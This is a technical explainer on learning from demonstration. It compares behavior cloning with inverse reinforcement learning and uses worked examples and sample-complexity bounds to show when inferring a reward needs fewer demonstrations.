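# Why teaching a reward can take far fewer demonstrations than teaching a policy

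## What is the difference between teaching a policy and teaching a reward?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of a teacher performing it. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into formulas. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what you are optimizing when you ride a bicycle. Most riders could show a beginner how to ride, but few could write down what they are optimizing.

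A learner can use such examples in two ways. It can copy the behavior (behavior cloning), or it can infer the goal behind the behavior and then work out how to reach that goal (inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL). According to a common argument, IRL needs far fewer examples because a short description of the goal also determines what to do in situations the teacher never showed. The argument has considerable merit, but it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss in a one-sentence summary.

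### The vocabulary, on a ride to work

Suppose a newcomer wants to cycle from home to work across a town, and a neighbor has done it for years. Each crossing is a *state*, the situation the rider is in. The streets leading out of a crossing are the *actions* available there. The *dynamics* are the rule for which state follows when the rider takes an action in a given state, which here means which crossing a street leads to. On a street map the next crossing is certain, but in general the dynamics give probabilities, as when a drawbridge sometimes forces the rider to take another route.

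A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The newcomer's policy would be a list of the street to take at each crossing in town, including crossings the neighbor never passes. A single memorized route is only part of a policy, because it gives no action for the crossings a rider might reach after a wrong turn.

A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the teacher tries to make the total score over time as large as possible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way of writing one, as a weighted sum:

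R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

The φ's are *features*, measured properties of a state or action, and the w's are *reward weights*, which set how much each feature counts. Suppose the neighbor cares about two features, minutes on the road and minutes in heavy traffic, and each has weight −1. From the station to the next crossing, the neighbor can take the main road, which takes 4 minutes, all in heavy traffic, or a back street, which takes 6 minutes, none in heavy traffic. The main road scores −8 and the back street −6, so the back street is the better choice.

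*Planning* is the computation that turns a reward and the dynamics into a policy. Comparing streets one at a time is not enough for this, because a pleasant street can lead to a bad crossing. A planner therefore gives each state a value V(s), the best total reward obtainable from there on, which has to satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the simplest way to solve the equation. The method starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. With γ below 1, the guesses converge to the only solution, and the best action in each state is whichever one attains the maximum. On the ride to work, the value of the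 last street is first included in the value of the crossing next to the office, then in the values of the crossings beyond it, until every crossing in town has a value and a best street.

### Two learners, step by step

Both learners start from *demonstrations*, which can be single choices (this crossing, that street) or records of whole rides.

A behavior-cloning learner treats the demonstrations as labeled data, much as a program does when it learns to sort photographs. It fixes a *policy class*, the set of policies it considers possible, and picks the member that best reproduces the shown actions in the shown states. After that, it only applies the chosen policy. It needs neither a reward nor the dynamics, and Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count as an advantage that it takes less computation. Its choice at a crossing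 missing from the demonstrations depends on the policy class. A *table learner*, which stores one action per state, has no information about which street to take there. A neural network will choose a street based on similar crossings in its data, and may choose the wrong one. Bajgar and colleagues also point out that the training states are the ones the expert visits, while the learner may visit different ones after it makes a mistake.

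An IRL learner fixes a *reward class* instead, for example every reward that puts some weight on minutes and some on traffic. It also assumes a model of how the teacher's choices depend on the reward. In the simplest model, the teacher always acts optimally. The learner then searches its class for a reward that makes the demonstrated behavior optimal or nearly so. If the neighbor takes the back street by the station, the learner rules out every pair of weights that would have favored the main road. To check a candidate reward, the learner has to work out by planning how a teacher with that reward would behave. Bajgar and colleagues note that in the original Bayesian version of IRL, the learner may have to solve the whole planning problem thousands of times during one inference. When the search ends, the learner plans once more with the reward it has chosen, which gives it a street to take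 at every crossing in town.

Both learners end up with a policy. To extend what they learned from the crossings in the demonstrations to all the others, the cloner relies on similarity between states, while the IRL learner uses the reward and the map together.

The field's terms overlap. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats IRL as the part of imitation learning concerned with why the expert acts, while Rawat and Rust contrast IRL with imitation learning. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, reserve "apprenticeship learning" for learning a policy, but the best-known work with that phrase in its title, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), learns its policy by inferring a reward.

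### Where the claim comes from

"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first IRL algorithms, is the usual source for the claim that a reward defines a task better than a policy does. Ng and Russell call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" available, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Arora and Doshi credit the point about transfer to a separate paper by Russell, which introduced IRL.

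Ng and Russell offer the remark as a reason to study the problem. What they prove is something else. Take a policy that chooses an action a₁ in every state (relabeling the actions makes any deterministic policy look like this). As The Gradient reports the theorem, the policy is optimal for a list of state rewards R if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ⪰ 0

The P's are tables of transition probabilities, one for each action. The factor (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying it by P_a₁ gives the average value of the next state after a₁, and multiplying by P_a gives the same for the rival action. The condition therefore means that, in every state, no rival action leads to a better next state on average than a₁ does.

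This theorem takes the complete policy as its input. A learner with the complete policy already has everything cloning could give it, so the theorem cannot show that IRL saves demonstrations. It also doesn't show that rewards are short. Very many rewards satisfy the condition, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose among them by preferring a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and small rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. Succinctness is therefore a preference they build into the search. They also give a version for sampled trajectories, with a reward linear in features, which is closer to the setting where IRL could save demonstrations. Slides from McGill University (2024) list the claim that rewards are succinct under the motivation for IRL and label it a "presupposition," which is fair.

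Later accounts repeat the idea, often with a hedge attached. Slides for a University of Toronto course call the policy "typically very complex" and the reward "often fairly succinct," and note that cloning assumes a simple policy. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the noise of the dynamics is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward survives and at most needs extending to new states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the reward transferring to unseen dynamics "in principle." Rawat and Rust describe IRL as learning a reward from limited data and then training, in simulation, behavior that fits human preferences outside the demonstrated situations. Bajgar and colleagues write that it "can offer better generalization," usually at the price of needing a model of the environment or access to it. Piot and colleagues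 put their doubt in a subtitle, *Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?*

### What "fewer demonstrations" can mean

The number of demonstrations a learner needs depends on who picks them. A teacher can take the newcomer straight to the station, where traffic and time favor different choices, so the rider's choice is informative. Researchers call a set of chosen examples that suffices for correct behavior everywhere a *teaching set*. Recordings of the neighbor's ordinary commutes repeat the same crossings every morning, and at many of them any sensible rider would do the same thing. The size of the smallest possible teaching set is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary commutes a learner needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an arrangement in between, where a designer picks the environment and lets the expert act in it. This makes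 sense where rearranging the environment is easier than collecting demonstrations.

Demonstrations can also be counted in different units. A ride through 30 crossings is one trajectory, or 30 state-action pairs. Bajgar and colleagues write their data as pairs, while Arora and Doshi use trajectories. Someone who reports that a reward learner needed one demonstration and a cloner needed 30 may be describing the same ride twice. Multiplying by 30 isn't enough to convert between the units, because the pairs in one ride all lie along one path and don't cover the far side of town.

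The last ambiguity is how to measure success. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the learner's policy and the expert's under the true reward, where those are available. They explain that matching actions, such as taking the same streets as the neighbor, is a poor measure because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task, and two different policies can both be optimal.

Suppose road works add 3 minutes to the back street by the station, so that it now scores −9 against the main road's −8. A learner with the right reward and an updated map switches to the main road, but the cloned policy keeps recommending the back street until someone supplies new demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a common practical case, in which demonstrations are easy to get in a simulator but the robot has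 to work in the real world. Economists also want to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under Denmark's long-standing high tax on new cars, then computed what would happen under tax rates with little precedent in the data. Their model predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gasoline would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A summary of past purchases could not easily have produced that forecast. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that such transfer has no general guarantee, though, because demonstrations in one environment can fit several rewards that favor different behavior in another.

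### The premises of the argument

Spelled out, the case for teaching a reward needs five things to be true.

1. **The reward is compact.** It has to take fewer numbers to pin down than the policy does. The neighbor's reward has two weights, and a town has hundreds of crossings. But rewards can be enormous. Rawat and Rust cite an application to Google Maps in which Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It improved global route quality by 16 to 24%, so IRL was worth doing there, though hardly because the reward was short. A suitable reward also has to exist, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks none does. Suppose a commuter may take the bridge both ways or the tunnel both ways, but must not mix them. Any reward on place and action that makes both permitted round trips optimal makes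 the mixed ones optimal too, unless the state also records the morning's choice.

2. **The learner has the right features.** Abbeel and Ng assume a reward that is a linear combination of known features. If the neighbor avoids a street because of a loose dog, no weights on minutes and traffic will explain the detour properly.

3. **The learner can plan.** It needs the dynamics, or a simulator, or a good estimate of them. A poor estimate is dangerous, because, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn, optimization tends to exploit a model's errors, favoring plans that look good only in the model. It also needs the computing power. One pass of the simple planning method above takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

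4. **The demonstrations single out a good enough reward.** They need not reveal the true one. Abbeel and Ng's method may never recover the expert's reward and still yields a policy that performs close to the expert's. What the learner has to rule out are the rewards that fit the examples and lead to bad actions elsewhere.

5. **The teacher acts as assumed.** Many methods allow for some error. The model that Bajgar and colleagues use gives each action a probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. With α = 1, the neighbor takes the back street about 88% of the time and the main road on the remaining rides. A learner that assumed a flawless teacher, and saw both choices, would have to conclude that the two streets are equally good. With the weight on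 minutes held at −1, that puts the weight on traffic at −0.5, half its true size.

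## How can a few demonstrations settle what to do in states never shown?

A small example that can be worked out by hand shows how large the saving can be when all five premises hold.

### Two demonstrations for 1,000 states

A walker has to get past a muddy field from one of 1,000 starting places, which are the states, numbered 1 to 1,000. In every state, the walker can either go straight through the field, crossing 100 cells of mud, or take a detour on dry ground, which takes i plain steps from state i. Either action completes the walk. Each plain step gives a reward of −1, and each mud cell gives −3.005. Going through the mud therefore gives a total reward of −300.5 from every state, while the detour gives −i, so the best policy takes the detour in states 1 to 300 and the mud in states 301 to 1,000.

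A table learner needs 1,000 demonstrations, each showing the teacher's action in one state. After 999 of them, it can still only guess what to do in the last state.

Now take a learner that knows the length of every route and the cost of a plain step, and lacks only the cost of a mud cell, c. The teacher shows it two choices:

- In state 300 the teacher takes the detour. For an optimal teacher this means that 300 ≤ 100c, so c is at least 3.
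- In state 301 the teacher goes through the mud. This means that 100c ≤ 301, so c is at most 3.01.

The two demonstrations show that c, the cost of crossing the field, is between 300 and 301. The learner doesn't need a more exact value to choose the best action in the other 998 states. It should take the detour if it is shorter than 300 steps and cross the field if the detour is longer than 301. The same two demonstrations would be enough for a million states, while the table learner would need a million demonstrations.

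The trick works because one unknown number decides every state. The choice in state 300 is evidence about c, and c matters in state 17 and state 950 too. A table learner has no such link between its entries. (It is also an easy opponent. A policy learner that considered only cutoff rules, of the form "take the detour up to some length," could learn this policy from the same two demonstrations.)

The teacher has to pick the right two states, though. If it shows the detour in state 100 and the mud in state 900, the learner knows only that c lies between 1 and 9, which leaves 799 states undecided. Showing states 290 and 310 leaves 19 undecided. The worst possible mistake in those 19 is to cross the mud from state 291, which costs 300.5 instead of 291, or about 3% more. Only one pair of states teaches the policy exactly, but a teacher who can accept small losses has many good pairs to choose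 from.

### Demonstrations as constraints on the weights

The same reasoning works with any number of unknown weights, as long as the reward is linear in features. Write μ(s,a) for the *feature expectations* of action a in state s. This is a list with one entry per feature, giving the expected discounted total of that feature for someone who takes a in s and follows the teacher's policy from then on. The total reward from doing so is the weighted sum w·μ(s,a). If the teacher is optimal and chooses a in s, then a must be at least as good as each alternative:

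w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0, for every action b

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) uses this inequality to choose demonstrations for an IRL learner. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) traces it to Ng and Russell, whose matrix condition is equivalent to it when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Each possible list of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The inequality puts a flat boundary through the origin of this space and keeps the points on one side, which form a *half-space*. After several demonstrations, the remaining points are those that lie in every half-space. These points form a cone with its tip at the origin, because doubling every weight changes no decision. Brown and Niekum call the set of all weights under which a policy is optimal its *behavioral equivalence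 class*. A teacher succeeds when the demonstrations alone narrow the learner's cone to this set.

The walker's reward has two weights, w_m for a mud cell and w_p for a plain step, with no discounting. The detour in state 300 gives 300w_p − 100w_m ≥ 0, and the mud in state 301 gives 100w_m − 301w_p ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives −w_p ≥ 0, so the learner doesn't need to know beforehand that steps are unpleasant. The remaining weights make a mud cell between 3 and 3.01 times as bad as a plain step. The only other solution is the useless reward that is zero everywhere.

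With more than two actions, a single demonstration yields several inequalities, one for each action the teacher passed over, and a whole trajectory yields a set of them at every step. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback in a small grid with two features, allowing five queries of each kind. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights. A comparison ("this trajectory is better than that one"), a correction and an emergency stop each contribute only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the region most, because a person can compare trajectories with different starting points, while a demonstration only ranks what the teacher did against what else it could have done from the same place.

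Brown and Niekum illustrate the importance of the starting point with a grid of six cells, in two rows of three. The exit is at the top left, the cell next to it in the top row is grey, and the rest are white. The walker can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. From the top right cell, the short way out goes through the grey cell and the long way goes around it along the bottom row. The teacher takes the long way. With a discount factor of 0.9, that choice is optimal only if

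(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)w₀ = 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁

where w₀ is the weight on white cells and w₁ the weight on the grey cell. If a white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539. Without discounting the figure would be 3, since the long way replaces one grey cell with three white ones, but the later white cells count for a little less. The only other condition that matters is w₀ ≤ 0. Otherwise the walker would want to stay in the grid and collect reward.

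A demonstration that starts at the top right gives the learner both conditions in its first move, "down". Comparing "down" with "left" gives the limit on the grey cell, and comparing "down" with bumping into the wall gives w₀ ≤ 0, since the bump only adds one more white cell to the total. Together, these conditions determine the best action in all five cells from which the walker can move. A demonstration that starts in the bottom row, where a white route and a grey route are equally long, shows only that cells carry a penalty and that grey is no better than white. From that, a learner might conclude that grey and white carry the same penalty and walk straight through the grey cell from the top right.

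Weights that satisfy the full set of conditions can still lead the learner to a worse policy than the teacher's. For example, w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1 satisfy both conditions, but under those weights a walker loses nothing by staying on the white cells forever, so never leaving is optimal along with the teacher's policy. This contradicts Brown and Niekum's statement that any weights in the region lead to a policy as good as the teacher's, as long as they don't give every state the same reward. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) studies the same geometry for a learner that scores actions directly instead of planning, and rules out such ties by requiring the teacher's action to be strictly better than every alternative.

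### How the learner values the alternatives

The feature expectations μ(s,a) and μ(s,b) in the inequality assume that the walker follows the teacher's policy after the first action. The teacher can calculate them, but the learner can't because it is still trying to find that policy, so it has to plan with each candidate reward instead.

In the mud example this makes no difference, since each choice ends the walk, but it can matter a good deal when choices follow one another. Suppose the left path at a fork leads to a second fork, where one can go on through woods or along the shore, and the right path leads only to the shore. All the routes are equally long. The teacher prefers the woods, but demonstrates only the left turn at the first fork. The learner learns nothing from this about how woods compare with shore, because a walker who loves the shore could also turn left and then choose the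 shore at the second fork. The demonstration still looks sufficient in the teacher's calculation, because the teacher's policy goes from the left path into the woods, and the inequality therefore implies that woods are at least as good as shore.

Showing the whole walk fixes this, because the learner then also sees the choice at the second fork. When each action has only one possible outcome and the teacher demonstrates complete walks, a learner that plans can always rule out at least as much as the inequalities do. It has seen everything that follows the teacher's action, and it values each alternative by the best possible continuation, which is worth at least as much as the one the teacher would follow. This isn't guaranteed when the teacher shows only single state-action pairs.

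Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise a related objection for the case where the learner is a person watching a robot. Their delivery robot gets a penalty of 1 per step and an extra 3 for going through mud. It first takes a detour of two extra steps, which shows a person that mud is penalized but not by how much. It then drives through mud where avoiding it would take four extra steps, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. These two demonstrations give the two sides of the walker's wedge. A person watching the second one probably expects the robot to avoid the mud all the way, and learns from the mistake. The inequality instead compares the robot's path with paths that differ by one action and then follow the robot's policy. One of these avoids the mud at first and goes through it later, which is not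 optimal under any reward possible in this task.

Lee and colleagues therefore evaluate the alternatives using rewards the person might believe in at that point. In their user study, people who saw demonstrations chosen this way predicted the robot's behavior better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones. This mixed result is a reason to be cautious about using teaching sets designed for IRL algorithms to teach people.

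### Finding a small teaching set

Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations that most reduce the volume of the set of reward weights still possible. To estimate that volume, their method draws many random lists of weights from a box and counts how many fit the demonstrations so far. It then adds the trajectory that eliminates the most lists, and repeats. In one of their four navigation tasks, dark terrain uses ten times as much battery as light terrain. The method needed only one demonstration for this task, which began where a short route over dark ground and a long route over light ground were nearly equally good. This is the same idea as choosing state 300 in the mud example. When demonstrations began at random starting points, reaching similar performance took 8 to 16 times as many, depending on the task.

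Measuring volume by random sampling can miss a region as narrow as the walker's wedge. If the two weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, only about one random point in 7,200 falls inside the wedge between 3 and 3.01. A sample of 1,000 points will usually contain none, and it will usually contain none between 2.99 and 3.02 either, so the method can't distinguish states 300 and 301 from states 299 and 302. It stops once it has eliminated every point in its sample. Adding features makes the problem worse. The method also fails if the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, because the learner then gets an equation instead of an inequality. The region becomes flat, so its volume drops to zero, even though it may still contain many different rewards.

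Brown and Niekum avoid volumes by treating the search as a *set cover* problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The items are the half-spaces that bound the region of acceptable weights, and each possible demonstration is the set of half-spaces it supplies. Their algorithm plans once to get the teacher's policy, computes the feature expectations and lists all the half-spaces. It deletes the redundant ones, those already implied by the others, and then repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most missing half-spaces. For the walker, the list starts with 1,000 half-spaces, one per state. The detour in state 200 gives c ≥ 2, which is redundant because c ≥ 3 is also on the list. Only the half-spaces from states 300 and 301 remain, and no other state supplies either of them, so the minimum is two demonstrations.

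They tested this on 20 random 9×9 grids in which each cell had one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A Bayesian IRL learner estimated a reward from each teaching set, then used it to plan an action in each of the 81 cells.

| Method | State-action pairs | Wrong actions | Time to choose the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
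| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 19.6% | 27 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Set cover, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.74 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |

The volume method stopped far too early, and using 100 times as many samples added only about three demonstrations. Set cover left 0.7% of actions wrong, compared with 10% for about the same number of randomly drawn pairs. Because the demonstrations were single pairs, the 0.7% includes any errors caused by not knowing the teacher's later choices, so that missing information evidently did little harm on these grids.

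Seventeen demonstrations for 81 states is a modest saving. The learner needed about a fifth as many demonstrations as a table learner, while the walker needed one five-hundredth as many, partly because a 9×9 grid has a small table. Seventeen is also more than twice the number of features. When Brown and Niekum varied the number of features on a 6×6 grid, the number of demonstrations rose with it.

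People don't readily find demonstrations like these. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people recruited online to teach one of their four tasks by picking starting points on a map, from which the software drew the optimal path. Five of the 40 who got no advice chose an optimal set. The other 40 read a short explanation that a path is informative when the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 of them did so. Common mistakes included picking the longest path, because people thought more steps carried more information, and starting very close to the goal.

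A learner also needs fewer demonstrations if it knows that its teacher chose them carefully. Suppose it sees only the detour in state 300, which fits any mud cost of 3 or more. A teacher whose cutoff was at 600 would have had no reason to pick state 300, so the learner can guess that the cutoff is at state 300 and needs one demonstration instead of two. Brown and Niekum built a version of Bayesian IRL that reasons this way, favoring rewards under which the demonstrations look informative as well as optimal. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than the standard version. But if the teacher didn't choose state 300 and just happened to start there, the learner will put the cutoff in the wrong place.

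Other learners need more demonstrations. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that keeps a single estimate of the reward and moves it a limited distance after each demonstration. Because this learner doesn't store half-spaces, showing it states 300 and 301 once generally wouldn't be enough. The teacher chooses each demonstration after observing the learner's current policy. If suitable demonstrations are always available, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, so each additional decimal place in the reward parameters takes about the same number of demonstrations.

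### Why k features do not mean k demonstrations

When a reward has two features, the acceptable weights form a wedge in a plane. A wedge has two edges, so two well-chosen state-action pairs are enough to determine it, unless the teacher is exactly indifferent somewhere. With three features, the number of demonstrations needed is no longer always close to the number of features.

Add brambles to the walker's world, and let the true cost of a mud cell, m, and of a bramble cell, t, both be 3. A plain step still costs 1. Suppose there are only eight states, each with two routes:

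| Routes on offer | Teacher takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mud cell, or 2 steps | the steps | m ≥ 2 |
| 1 mud cell, or 4 steps | the mud | m ≤ 4 |
| 1 bramble cell, or 2 steps | the steps | t ≥ 2 |
| 1 bramble cell, or 4 steps | the brambles | t ≤ 4 |
| 2 mud and 2 bramble cells, or 9 steps | the steps | m + t ≥ 4.5 |
| 2 mud and 2 bramble cells, or 15 steps | the mud and brambles | m + t ≤ 7.5 |
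| 2 mud cells, or 2 bramble cells and 3 steps | the mud | m ≤ t + 1.5 |
| 2 bramble cells, or 2 mud cells and 3 steps | the brambles | t ≤ m + 1.5 |

On a chart with m on one axis and t on the other, the costs that satisfy all eight conditions form an octagon. Each condition supplies one side, so none is redundant. Without the second row, for example, the learner could infer that m is 4.4 and t is 3, which fits the other seven demonstrations. It would then wrongly take the 4-step detour in the state from the second row. This learner has three features and needs eight demonstrations, as many as a table learner needs, so teaching the reward doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations here.

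A world with three features can require any number of demonstrations, not just eight. Additional states with other mixtures of mud, brambles and steps can cut off the octagon's corners, then the corners of the new shape, and so on, adding sides each time. The polygon's sides correspond to the faces of the three-dimensional cone of weights, and Bharti and colleagues point out that a cone in three or more dimensions can have arbitrarily many faces.

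The number of actions also affects how many demonstrations are needed. A demonstration in a state with |A| actions gives at most |A| − 1 faces, so a region with F faces needs demonstrations in at least F/(|A| − 1) states. The walker has two actions, so each demonstration gives at most one face. In one illustration by Bharti and colleagues, demonstrations in two states give all six faces of the cone.

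Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of demonstrations is NP-hard for their learner, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. When each choice ends the walk, as it does in all the mud examples, an IRL learner faces the same inequalities, so the problem is NP-hard for that learner too. In practice, one can pick demonstrations greedily, as Brown and Niekum do. They state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the optimum, but that is the standard bound for covering as much as possible with a fixed number of picks. For a complete cover, the number of demonstrations picked greedily can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of faces one demonstration can supply. Bharti and colleagues state the guarantee for their own approximate method in this logarithmic form.

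All of this concerns exact teaching. A teacher in the world of mud and brambles could show only the first four rows of the table, which confine m and t to between 2 and 4. The learner would then be right in those four states, apart from ties, but might be wrong in the other four, where each mistake adds 3 to a walk whose cost should be between 6 and 12. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. In the walker's original world, the undecided states were close calls and mistakes in them added very little, but having few features doesn't guarantee that.

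## How many demonstrations are needed when the teacher does not choose them?

Most demonstrations are recordings of people doing a task, and nobody chooses the starting points to be informative. In the walker's world, a teacher who doesn't choose the starting points begins from random states instead of states 300 and 301.

### Twenty random starts

Suppose the learner sees the teacher's choice in 20 states, each drawn uniformly at random from the 1,000. The chance that all 20 draws miss a particular state is (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.98, so a table learner has no information about roughly 98% of the states.

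A learner that lacks only the cost of mud does much better. Only the states between the longest detour it saw the teacher take and the shortest one it saw the teacher refuse stay undecided. Take the state j places above the cutoff, which is state 300 + j. It is undecided if none of the 20 draws fell among the j states from 301 up to and including it, and the chance of that is (1 − j/1,000)²⁰. Adding these chances over all j gives the expected number of undecided states above the cutoff, which is close to

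1,000 × ∫₀¹ (1 − x)²⁰ dx = 1,000/21 ≈ 48

The states below the cutoff add nearly the same number. There are only 300 of them, but a gap that long is so unlikely that this limit hardly affects the sum. The learner is undecided in about 2/21 of the states, or 9.5%. With n random demonstrations, the undecided share is about 2/(n + 1). A table learner needs about 2,350 random demonstrations to bring its undecided share down to 9.5%. A policy learner limited to cutoff rules would again match the learner that infers the mud cost.

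The difference in reward is even larger. The best policy costs 255.5 per walk on average. If the learner sets the cost of the field halfway between its two limits, it chooses wrongly in about 24 states on average, but it loses only about half a step per walk because all of those states are near the cutoff. The table learner, which tosses a coin in each state it hasn't seen, loses about 142 per walk.

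Getting every state right takes many more demonstrations. The learner of the mud cost has to see both state 300 and state 301, which takes 1,500 random draws on average, and the table learner needs about 7,500 to see all 1,000 states. When the teacher chose the states, the two learners needed 2 and 1,000 demonstrations. Random sampling therefore removes most of the reward learner's advantage if the policy must be perfect, but little of it if small losses are acceptable.

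These figures assume that the learner starts its walks from the same distribution of states as the teacher. If the teacher only started from states 1 to 100, the learner would find out that the penalty for crossing the field is about 100 or more. That is enough for walks from those states, but not for a walk from state 500. The general bounds below also depend on this assumption.

### Matching feature totals

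The best-known bound for a reward learner comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes k known features, each between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner knows the dynamics, can plan, and sees m whole trajectories from a teacher who doesn't have to be optimal.

The learner estimates the teacher's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the m trajectories. It then picks an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the teacher beats that policy by the widest margin. Planning with those weights gives a second policy. The learner then finds the weights under which the teacher beats both policies by the widest margin, plans again, and repeats until no weights give the teacher more than a small margin. Some mixture of the policies it has found, with one drawn at random at the start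 of each trajectory, then has nearly the same feature expectations as the teacher.

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's by no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof has three steps.

1. The expected total reward of a policy is w·μ, so if the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the teacher's, the two totals differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are.
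2. The discounted total of one feature along one trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expectation. Here it makes the chance that the estimate for one feature, multiplied by 1 − γ, is off by more than τ at most 2·exp(−2τ²m). The chance that any of the k features is off by that much is at most k times larger.
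3. With τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k), the whole list of k estimates is within ε/2 of the truth. Setting the failure chance to δ and solving for m gives the bound. The other half of ε covers the margin at which the learner stops.

The number of states doesn't appear because the learner uses the demonstrations only to estimate k averages and leaves the rest to planning.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid that can be used to compare all the bounds. The grid has 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and four possible moves, and each move has a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. It is divided into 64 square regions, each with its own reward, so k = 64. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100. If the learner may lose at most 10 of that, with 95% certainty, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories.

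In the experiment, the learner came close to the teacher's performance after a few trajectories. It was compared with a learner that copied the teacher's action in cells it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, and with two that learned one rule per region. All three needed far more demonstrations. The region rules did better than copying with few demonstrations, but they never matched the teacher because the best move varies within a region. In a second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The learner recognizably imitated each style from that one drive. The theorem gives no guarantee for a single trajectory, so its bound is a poor guide to how many demonstrations the method needs in practice.

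Part of the excess is easy to remove. Because the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the difference in total reward can't be larger than the error in the single worst feature. It is enough to estimate each feature to within ε/2, and the factor k in front of the bound disappears:

m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For the grid this gives about 1,600 trajectories, and the number needed now grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use an algorithm suited to this error measure. They treat the problem as a repeated game in which one side picks policies and the other picks weights, and solve it with the multiplicative-weights method. Their learner can also substantially outperform the teacher. If more of each feature is known to be good, and some policy collects more of every feature than the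 teacher does, that policy earns more reward than the teacher's under any weights the other side might pick.

The scale of the weights deserves some suspicion, though. If the reward is spread evenly over ten regions, each pays only 0.1 per step. The best possible total is then 10, and a guarantee of losing at most 10 is worthless. A fairer test lets every region pay anything from 0 to 1 per step. The largest error then occurs at one of the 2⁶⁴ rewards in which each region pays exactly 0 or 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every one of these rewards instead of to the 64 features gives

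m ≥ (2/ε²) · log(2 · 2⁶⁴/δ) ≈ 9,600

where ε is now the fraction of the maximum total that the learner may lose, or 0.1. The number of possible rewards is astronomical, but only its logarithm counts. This is the general pattern for reward learners, and the number of cells is still absent.

### When nothing connects the states

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case without features. Episodes last H steps, and the reward is arbitrary except that it lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner gets N whole trajectories. A deterministic teacher's action may depend on both the state and the step.

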